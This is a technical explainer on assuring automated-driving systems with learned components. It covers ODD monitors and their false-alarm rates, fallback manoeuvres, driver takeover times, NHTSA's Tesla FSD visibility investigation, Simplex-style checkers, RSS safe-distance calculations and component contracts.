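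They also used simulation runs to learn more precise ODD limits automatically, and the published results show why an engineer should review such limits. At 60 km/h without rain, one rule puts the car outside the ODD because its speed exceeds 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside under the same light and visibility. In heavy rain at the same speed, the car is inside the ODD only if visibility is worse than about 2.6 km.

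### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose the example car's input monitor checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal images. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the car leaves its envelope once in 100 hours, the monitor raises 3,600 false alarms for every real exit. Reducing this to one false alarm in 1,000 hours would require a false alarm rate of one in 36 million checks.

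An obvious remedy is to respond only to several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with a probability of 0.001³, or about once in 28,000 hours of driving. But a raindrop on the lens or a low sun doesn't disappear within a tenth of a second. Suppose that after each false alarm, the next image has a 90% chance of causing another. The same 36 alarms then come in runs that last ten images on average, so there are only 3.6 runs an hour, but most of them are long enough to get past the filter. If the car responds after k alarms in a row, the number of false responses per hour is

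3.6 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

| Alarms required in a row | False responses per hour, if independent | False responses per hour, if correlated | Distance travelled at 50 km/h while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 2.9 | 3 m |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 1.4 | 13 m |
| 79 | Practically 0 | 0.001 | 108 m |

With correlated alarms, the car would have to wait almost eight seconds to limit false responses to one in 1,000 hours. Waiting also makes real exits harder to detect. If the monitor has a 70% chance of recognising a real exit in each image, independent of the other images, it takes more than 11 seconds on average to raise ten alarms in a row.

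Hodge and colleagues note that most of the methods they review do not account for how data change over time. The maker should therefore measure false alarms over many hours of continuous driving. A test on 100,000 unrelated photographs gives the false-alarm rate per image but not how long runs of consecutive false alarms last.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the car does next. In SMIRK, a false alarm could prevent the car from braking for a real person. If the example car instead slows from 50 to 40 km/h, a false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds. Stopping in traffic is more dangerous, so the maker can let a single alarm reduce the speed and require stronger evidence before the car stops.

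### Continuing within a smaller envelope

Slowing down is a simple case of an idea in Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. Colwell proposed that a car keep a representation of its ODD and change it while driving to match what the car can still do. If part of the system fails, the car can then continue wherever its remaining abilities are sufficient.

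*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* describes the version that Colwell and colleagues published. Health monitors report the system's state to a manager, which determines the restricted domain. Another monitor checks whether the car is operating within that domain, and a supervisor selects the mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

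If the example car's radar fails, the camera detector would have to be a hundred times as reliable on wet nights, so the software removes wet nights from the envelope. On a dry afternoon the car may still be able to finish its trip. A car already driving on a wet night could continue at a lower speed only if the maker has shown in advance that this is safe. At 30 km/h it needs 13 metres to stop on a wet street instead of 31, but the detector still has to find the pedestrian at that distance.

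Each restricted domain needs its own evidence. If five components can each work or fail, there are 32 combinations, and for each one the maker has to either show which conditions are safe or have the car stop. It makes sense to prepare restricted domains for a few common faults and have the car stop for any others.

The car also has to monitor its own capabilities. *Supporting Safe Decision Making* mentions a proposal by Koopman and colleagues that a vehicle occasionally perform manoeuvres to test what it can still do. Braking briefly and gently on an empty street might reveal poor grip that no camera can detect, though the result would hold only for that stretch of road.

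Colwell implemented the concept to show that it was viable, but the published version did not specify how the driving algorithms would use the monitoring results. A planner that doesn't receive the new speed limit will keep planning for the old one. *Supporting Safe Decision Making* argues that a car should be able to adapt its decisions to its remaining abilities, and that it may also need a separate fallback because such decisions can take seconds.

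### Stopping when no smaller envelope fits

If the example car cannot continue safely, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Braking at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h takes seven seconds and 48 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² halves both figures but gives the driver behind less time to react.

The car still has to perceive the road during those seconds. If fog has made the camera useless, the car has to rely on its radar, its map and what it detected before the fog. The maker has to set the trigger early enough that the car still has the sensors it needs for the manoeuvre. Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car in the middle of a foggy lane is hard for other drivers to see.

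*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. The paper concludes that the capabilities a vehicle must retain may differ between faults, depending on whether it has to keep driving or only stop. A car that will stop in its lane needs brakes and some view of the road ahead, while one that will pull over must also be able to steer and check for cyclists beside it.

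Loba and colleagues work through the argument for an ODD exit in a case study of automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. Their top claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves the ODD, and they support it with three claims:

- The truck determines the ODD attributes correctly, including the type of road and the snowfall.
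- It recognises from these attributes that it has left the ODD.
- It then actually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Their general template lacked the last claim. They added it for this case, and treat its absence as a sign that the template needs improvement. The claim is easy to overlook if one team builds the monitor and another builds the manoeuvre.

Loba and colleagues also suggest indicators for checking the argument once trucks are in service, such as how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall and how often a triggered manoeuvre brings the truck to a safer state. The trucks can record the outcome of each manoeuvre but not the snowfall they fail to detect, so the maker would need weather stations or stored images to find those cases. If the failure rate is too high, the maker may have to restrict the ODD or change the sensors.

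The case study is an illustration without test data, and it covers only exits from the ODD. The maker of a truck with a learned detector would need a similar set of claims about unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD.

### Handing over to a driver

A car with a driver can also hand over control, but the driver needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

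The time drivers take to resume control varies widely around the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. People would probably react faster in an emergency, but a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

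At level 3, the driver is allowed to look away, so the maker has to plan for the time the driver needs to take over. The system has to predict when the car will leave the envelope, keep driving safely until the driver takes over, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't. If the maker allows ten seconds for a handover at 60 km/h, the car has to recognise a fog bank from at least 167 metres away, or be able to drive safely in the fog for the rest of the ten seconds.

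With driver assistance, the maker relies on the driver to be watching already, so the safety argument also needs evidence that drivers can tell when to intervene, even without an alert. Telling when to intervene is difficult if a camera is dazzled, because the driver may still see the road well and have no reason to suspect a problem. An alert would help if the system detected the problem early enough for the driver to act.

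### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns this problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

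The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from about 2.4 million.

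NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the driver got a late alert or none. So the monitor gave no useful warning when the cameras' view was impaired, which is when the driver most needed one.

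Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Any safety case for such a monitor should answer many of the same questions. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise and requests Tesla's research on driver reaction times.

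The letter requests the thresholds, the counts of correct and false alarms, and the sizes of the training and test datasets for two versions of the "Vision Failsafe". This suggests that the monitor is itself a learned component. Tesla would then need evidence that the monitor works in fog, glare and dust, as it must have for the driving system.

NHTSA also asks what trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking and slowdowns related to poor visibility. Fewer false alarms make a system more pleasant to use, but if Tesla reduced them by raising a threshold, the system may also miss more real problems. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Removing the chime is a concern because, in research on takeover times, people respond faster to a sound than to a visual signal alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons for the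 changes and for any tests of their effect on safety.

Drivers' beliefs about the system's limits also matter. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to explain public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

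Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show how often the monitor fails. NHTSA has asked for the distance driven in each mode, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In the July letter, NHTSA still called the problem an "alleged defect" and had not decided whether the vehicles needed a recall.

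## Limiting what the vehicle may do, whatever the learned component proposes

The monitors on the example car can miss a person its detector never learned to recognise, and an alarm may come too late to help. A maker can also limit the car's movements without waiting for an alarm. Suppose the car has a learned planner that proposes a path and a speed ten times a second. A simpler function, the checker, tests each proposal before it reaches the steering and brakes. The checker accepts the proposal, corrects it (by lowering the speed, for example) or replaces it with a fallback such as braking to a stop. It applies the same test regardless of how the planner produced the proposal.

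### How a simple function can overrule a complex one

Control engineers know this design as the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The wrapper then goes through the list once to check the order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program has many bugs.

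There is no such test for a steering command, because nobody can easily tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is a checker that rejects any command that could put the system in a state from which the simple controller can't recover, and lets the rest through. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can handle.

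In a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar idea to automated driving and calls the two parts the doer and the checker.

Without a checker, the maker of the example car has to show that the planner never proposes a dangerous movement anywhere in the operating envelope. With one, the maker has to show something else:

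- The checker rejects every proposal after which the fallback could no longer prevent a collision.
- The fallback works whenever the car needs it.
- The planner cannot bypass, corrupt or delay either of them.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, state this kind of claim mathematically for an emergency brake. If S is the set of known safe states, the maker has to show that braking from any state in S keeps the car in S. The brake is easier to verify than a neural network because the maker can choose a simple S and a simple braking rule.

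Koopman suggests testing the design by assuming that the doer is trying to cause a crash and knows every detail of the system. If the doer could succeed, it is relevant to safety, and the maker has to develop it with the same rigour as the checker. A planner that can switch the checker off by reporting that the road is clear would fail this test.

The planner's quality still matters, because if it often proposes dangerous actions, the car will repeatedly brake hard and the drivers behind may run into it. The fallback may also be hard to verify, especially if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe.

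### The safe distance behind another car

To build a checker, the maker has to define which states are safe. The best-known definition for road traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives formulas for five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited.

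For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they imagine the worst case that a careful driver should be ready for. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and might even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but less hard than the car ahead. The minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time and a the strongest acceleration during that time. The car behind brakes at b or harder, and the car ahead brakes at B at most.

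Suppose the example car is following another car, both at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The example car responds within 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and can brake at 4 m/s². The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Distance covered during the response time at the current speed | 6.94 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
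| (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) | Braking distance from the new speed of 14.9 m/s | 27.71 m |
| − v_f² / (2B) | Braking distance of the car ahead | −12.06 m |
| d | Minimum safe distance | 22.8 m |

The result is close to the 25 metres that the German rule of thumb of half the speed gives.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This works if the car ahead brakes harder, because the gap then keeps shrinking until both cars are stationary. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that it can fail if the car behind has better brakes. Suppose the example car can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead only at 4. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, but the example car would be faster for the first second or so and would need a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid touching the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

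RSS also defines a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. During its response time, the car may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car ahead. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment. The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B and doesn't roll backwards.

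*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following the model don't collide longitudinally and that the model is optimal in that direction. It also translates the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can compare it with a simulator.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS fits the Simplex design well. The complex controller drives until the gap is too short, and then the proper response takes over. The complex controller resumes only once the gap exceeds the limit by some margin, which should prevent the two from alternating when the gap is close to the limit.

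The checker can also test the example car against each surrounding vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration. This keeps the computation small even in heavy traffic.

If the obstacle ahead is stationary, the last term of the formula disappears and the car needs 34.9 metres. The earlier limit of 44 km/h for wet nights, when the detector finds pedestrians reliably only up to 25 metres away, assumed that the car does not accelerate during its half-second response. If the planner may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, the limit falls to about 41 km/h. The maker can keep the 44 km/h limit by having the checker forbid acceleration on wet nights once the car reaches that speed.

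### Checking everywhere the others could go

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a checker that calculates all the places other road users could reach. The checker can then judge whether it would be safe to swerve, which it couldn't do with only a formula for the distance between two cars. It sits between the planner and the controller that moves the car. It needs only the planned path and a list of detected obstacles, so makers can change the planner without having to certify it.

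The calculation starts from the position and speed of each road user, allowing for possible measurement errors. The software then works out every position the road user could occupy at each later moment without breaking the traffic rules. If the car's path, widened to allow for possible steering errors, never overlaps these areas, the path is safe.

The areas grow quickly. If a car doing 50 km/h may brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², its possible positions along the lane span 5 metres after one second and 20 metres after two. Testing the planner's whole path would soon lead the checker to reject almost everything, so it tests only the beginning of the path, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place. While the car drives the first part, the software looks for a new emergency manoeuvre further along. If it can't find one, the car carries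 out the previous one. Pek and colleagues propose storing this manoeuvre in a redundant memory so that the car can still perform it if the main computer fails.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested a later version in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. For some, they wrote a malicious planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 36 km/h without reacting to a foam car in its lane, and then the checker stopped it just in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The researchers also simulated the movement of a foam pedestrian. The tests therefore show that a real car can carry out the manoeuvres, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have perceived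 moving road users in time.

The researchers also ran the checker on recordings of people driving a 17 km route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 movements, or 1.64%. Going by the percentages they report, 47 of the rejections were justified. In 26 of these the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was very uncertain, and in three a pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because the software did not account for the right-of-way rules.

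The drives took 23 minutes on average, so there were more than two false alarms a minute, although some came from the same situation. The longest unjustified manoeuvre would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice this, but a driver close behind might. Adding the right-of-way rules should remove more than half of the false alarms.

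The same group reports in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) that the car executed only safe paths in critical urban scenarios, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to driving decisions by a large language model. SanDRA computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, so the car always has one available if the model's decision is dangerous.

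A gentler emergency manoeuvre is more comfortable but leads to more interventions. If the example car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4, it takes twice as long to stop. The checker must then predict traffic over a longer period, and the possible positions of other vehicles spread over more of the road. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

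### Who decides what is reasonable to assume

Any useful checker has to make assumptions about how other road users will behave, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't protect itself against every possible movement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid this situation only by staying parked. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, since they may not. Their own method also makes an assumption, that others obey traffic rules, at least until it detects one of them breaking a rule.

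The choice of numbers has a large effect on the example car, as the following table shows for 50 km/h.

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 25.3 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 34.9 m |
| The example car takes 1 second to respond | 34.4 m |
| The example car can brake at 6 m/s² | 13.6 m |
| The example car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 50.6 m |

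If every car is 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,800 cars an hour with gaps of 22.8 metres, but only about 1,250 with gaps of 34.9 metres. A maker that assumes other cars will brake more gently can offer a faster service, and its competitors will be tempted to make the same assumption.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users a safety model has to consider in common driving situations. For the example car, these would include how hard the car ahead might brake. A reviewer can then check that the maker has stated each assumption. However, the standard does not prescribe values, so two makers can both comply with it and keep very different distances from the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, which could differ between people and machines, and between dry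 and icy roads.

Agreed values would also make safety envelopes more useful as a measure of driving. Engineers can calculate from a recording how often the car was closer than the minimum distance, by how much and for how long. This produces far more data than counting crashes, because a car can follow too closely many times without hitting anything. But a car that follows at 20 metres violates the envelope if the maker assumes braking at 4 m/s² and complies if the maker assumes 6 m/s², so comparisons between makers are meaningful only if they use the same assumptions. Engineers also have to separate the violations that the car caused from those in which another driver cut in.

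### When the checker works with the wrong distance

Everything so far depends on the checker having the positions of the other vehicles. Pek and Althoff explicitly assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. If the example car's detector misses a pedestrian, the checker has no distance to test and accepts the planner's proposal to drive on.

Smaller errors can also cause a collision. Suppose the true gap to the car ahead is 21 metres, but the sensors overestimate it by 10%. The checker compares the measured 23.1 metres with the required 22.8 and lets the car continue. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the example car has 1.8 metres too little room to stop and hits it at about 14 km/h. If the sensors also overestimate the other car's speed by 10%, the checker calculates a required distance of only 20.3 metres. Such errors violate the conditions of the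 RSS proof, though the proof itself is still correct.

One response is to give the checker its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems that can detect any given object. In the example car, the planner could rely mainly on the camera and the checker on the radar. But radar also makes mistakes, such as the false reflections from manhole covers that Rueß and Burton mention. If the checker brakes whenever the radar reports an obstacle, the car may brake for manhole covers. If it brakes only when the camera confirms the obstacle, it won't brake for obstacles the camera misses. The benefit also depends on how often the planner and checker fail together, which the maker has to estimate for the whole vehicle.

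*Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the main controller submit a certificate, which is evidence that its next action is safe. The checker intervenes if the evidence is inadequate, rather than using the sensors directly to decide. As in the sorting example, checking an answer can be much simpler than finding it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) develops this into an architecture in which the maker needs to trust only the checker and a few other parts, such as the sensors. It is difficult to decide what counts as evidence that a street is empty, since a sensor may also return nothing because it failed to detect someone.

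The maker can also widen the envelope to allow for measurement errors. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend RSS in this way. They choose an envelope large enough that

P(true envelope > applied envelope) ≤ risk threshold,

where the true envelope is the one that the car would need if it could observe everything perfectly.

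For the example car, suppose that errors in the measured gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. To limit the risk of an undetected violation to one in 1,000, the checker has to add 3.1 metres and require a reading of at least 25.9 metres, so the car would brake at the reading of 23.1 metres. Limiting the risk to one in a million requires a reading of 27.6 metres, only 1.7 metres more, because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Real sensors produce large errors more often, for example when they confuse two vehicles, so the maker has to measure how often they happen. Even a very wide margin does not help if the sensors miss a vehicle completely.

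A related method, PURSS, considers several possible versions of the scene and looks for actions that are safe in all of them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the confidence that the true scene is among these versions gives a lower bound on the probability that the chosen action is safe. Testers can use the same idea to judge perception by comparing the actions RSS would allow based on the car's own view of the scene with those it would allow based on a near-perfect reference. The checker allows the example car to keep its speed with a reading of 23.1 metres, but would require it to brake with the reference reading of 21 metres. This test is more useful than recall because it ignores errors that do not make a dangerous action seem safe.

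Wider margins can also leave the car stuck. In the thesis *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) notes that safety filters that use uncertain positions can stop a vehicle in front of a narrow passage even when it could pass safely. Van Dolderen tries to reduce this problem by adapting the filter to the confidence in the position estimate. The example car would often face this problem on a city street with vans parked on both sides.

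### Dividing the envelope to avoid permanent worst cases

Besides measurement errors, the checker has to allow for ice, worn brakes, steep hills and better tyres on the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second. If the car behind can brake at 0.6 to 1 g and the car ahead at 0.7 to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the distance rises to 695 metres. The largest distance in their table is 727 metres, for a car ahead that can brake at more than 1 g. That category has no upper limit, and 727 metres is the distance needed if the car ahead stops instantly.

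Few people would use a car that kept 700 metres from others on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues reject using probabilities in the formula to shorten the distance, because this would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They instead propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with strict limits on conditions such as friction and slope. The maker calculates the safe distance for the worst case in each micro-ODD. While driving, the car estimates which micro-ODD it is in and applies the corresponding distance.

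The example car might keep 13.6 metres on dry streets, 22.8 on wet ones and 50.6 whenever the temperature is below 3°C, based on braking at 6, 4 and 2 m/s² respectively. If it did not distinguish between these conditions, it would have to keep 50.6 metres at all times.

The proof for each micro-ODD is useful only if the car has picked the right one. If the example car classifies a wet street as dry, it keeps 13.6 metres from the car ahead. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the example car hits it at about 31 km/h. Koopman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty remains, but argue that it is easier to handle because it now concerns only which micro-ODD the car is in. The condition monitor has to determine this, so the maker needs evidence about rain and temperature sensors as well as a proof about distances.

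For the same reason, they advise against dividing the ODD more finely than the car can measure. A separate micro-ODD for oil on the road would serve little purpose if the car can't detect oil. Dividing the ODD is also worthwhile only where the car gains something in common situations. On icy hills, the car will have to be cautious whatever the exact gradient, so one large micro-ODD is enough.

The selection can account for what is likely to happen next. When a ball rolls into the street, the car should expect a child to follow and should slow to a very low speed. It should also slow down as it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, before it has any evidence of ice. But if it assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out, traffic would come to a standstill. Koopman and colleagues suggest using Bayesian methods to weigh such clues, but leave the mathematics to future work.

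Switching envelopes takes time because the car can't open a larger gap instantly. When a street becomes wet, the example car has a gap of 13.6 metres and needs 22.8. If it slows to 45 km/h while the car ahead continues at 50, it needs only 17.2 metres, but the gap stays too short for about another two and a half seconds. *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness* (Koopman, 2021), a patent application for micro-ODDs, proposes special envelopes for these transitions, which may ensure only reasonable behaviour rather than proven safety. The maker can reduce the risk by having the car switch at the first sign of rain, before the street is fully wet.

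### Road users who break the assumptions

Even in the right micro-ODD and with perfect sensors, the car can encounter another road user doing something the maker assumed nobody would do. Koopman and colleagues list examples such as a lead vehicle that hits a boulder and stops faster than its brakes allow, or one that swerves away to reveal a much slower vehicle. If the example car were following 22.8 metres behind a car that stopped instantly, it would hit that car at about 35 km/h.

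Pedestrians can also exceed the assumed limits. In their experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that people on foot move at no more than 2 m/s. A child running at 4 m/s covers 8 metres in two seconds, twice as far as this allows. The method used by Pek and colleagues drops an assumption about a person or vehicle as soon as it detects that they have violated it. This improves all later predictions, but the emergency manoeuvre the car has already prepared may no longer be safe.

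A much more common case is a driver who cuts in. Suppose this leaves the example car a gap of only 9 metres at 50 km/h. Under RSS, the other driver created the danger, but the example car still has to respond. If it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is safe again after about 0.8 seconds of braking, at 38 km/h. This is manageable once, but in dense traffic it may happen every few minutes, and each time the car slows down, it leaves room for another driver to cut in.

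According to studies cited in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, people in dense traffic balance safety and efficiency by tolerating a certain probability of violating the safety envelope. The paper proposes that an automated car do the same, with a specified limit on that probability. This would make the example car more useful at rush hour, and the maker would have to state the risk openly. But the checker would permit some violations that a strict envelope forbids, so the maker could no longer rely on the proof alone.

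Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer the whole objection by limiting what they promise. Their model is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but they accept that the car may still be involved in an accident. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the maker of the example car has set its safety goal in serious injuries per hour, and a passenger whose car runs into a lorry that has stopped dead is injured whoever was at fault. The maker therefore has to estimate from traffic data how often others break each assumption and how badly people are hurt when they do. The injury budget has to include crashes that the car could have avoided with a larger gap.

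## Combining component claims into a claim about the vehicle

The maker of the example car now has evidence about the detector, the monitors, the checker and the brakes. But the safety goal is stated in serious injuries per hour, which no test of a single part measures. Someone still has to show from these separate results that the car meets the goal. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats this as an open scientific problem.

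### Safe parts in an unsafe car

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace the incident to how the parts worked together. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults but met the minimum requirements for flight. The one judged healthier calculated the right commands, but one of its faults kept it from sending them to the pumps. A separate unit also monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both control computers had failed.

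The example car could fail in a similar way. Suppose it is travelling at 44 km/h on a wet night, and the detector reports a pedestrian at 25 metres, as required. To suppress false alarms, the tracker is specified to pass on a pedestrian only after three detections in a row. At ten frames per second, the two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h even though each part has met its specification.

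A car can also be safe with a weak part. The maker could accept a camera detector that fails in 3 of 1,000 encounters because the radar finds most of the people the detector misses. But this makes the detector's requirement depend on the radar. If a later redesign removes the radar, the unchanged detector is no longer good enough.

### What each part promises and assumes

Engineers can write down such dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a part promises and the conditions under which the promise holds. One part's promise can then serve as another part's assumption. For a wet night, the contracts in the example car might look like this:

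| Part | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor | The rain sensor works | Reports that the street is wet |
| Speed control | The monitor reports wet streets | Keeps the car at or below 44 km/h |
| Camera and radar | The car is doing at most 44 km/h and the pedestrian is visible | Report the pedestrian at 25 m, within 0.2 s |
| Tracker | Detections arrive within 0.2 s | Passes the pedestrian on within another 0.1 s |
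| Planner and checker | The pedestrian's position arrives within 0.3 s | Request braking within another 0.1 s |
| Brakes | The request arrives within 0.4 s and friction is at least 0.41 | Brake at 4 m/s² after another 0.1 s |

The times add up to the half second the maker assumed when calculating the stopping distance. A tracker that waits for three detections breaks its contract, so the maker can find the problem by analysis. The table also shows that no component guarantees the assumed friction. The maker has to ensure it by restricting the ODD or find a way to measure it.

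Every part in this chain has to work, so the failure probabilities add up. If part i breaks its promise with probability εᵢ when its assumptions hold, then

P(the chain fails) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

This is true even if the failures are related, because overlap only makes the total smaller. The maker allows 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter for the whole car and has reserved 3 × 10⁻⁵ for perception, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the other parts to share. Parts that back each other up are harder to deal with, because the maker can multiply their failure probabilities only if it knows that they fail independently.

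The probability that a part keeps its contract also depends on how the maker counts runs in which the contract's assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A simulated run satisfies the contract if A implies G, so every run in which the assumption is false counts as a success. Suppose the assumption is that it is a wet night, which is true in 2% of encounters, and the detector fails in half of those. The contract then holds in 99% of all encounters.

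Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, instead counts only the cases in which the assumption holds and requires that

P(A and G) / P(A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion. The same detector then scores 50%. A reviewer who sees "the contract holds with 99% probability" should ask which of these two figures it is.

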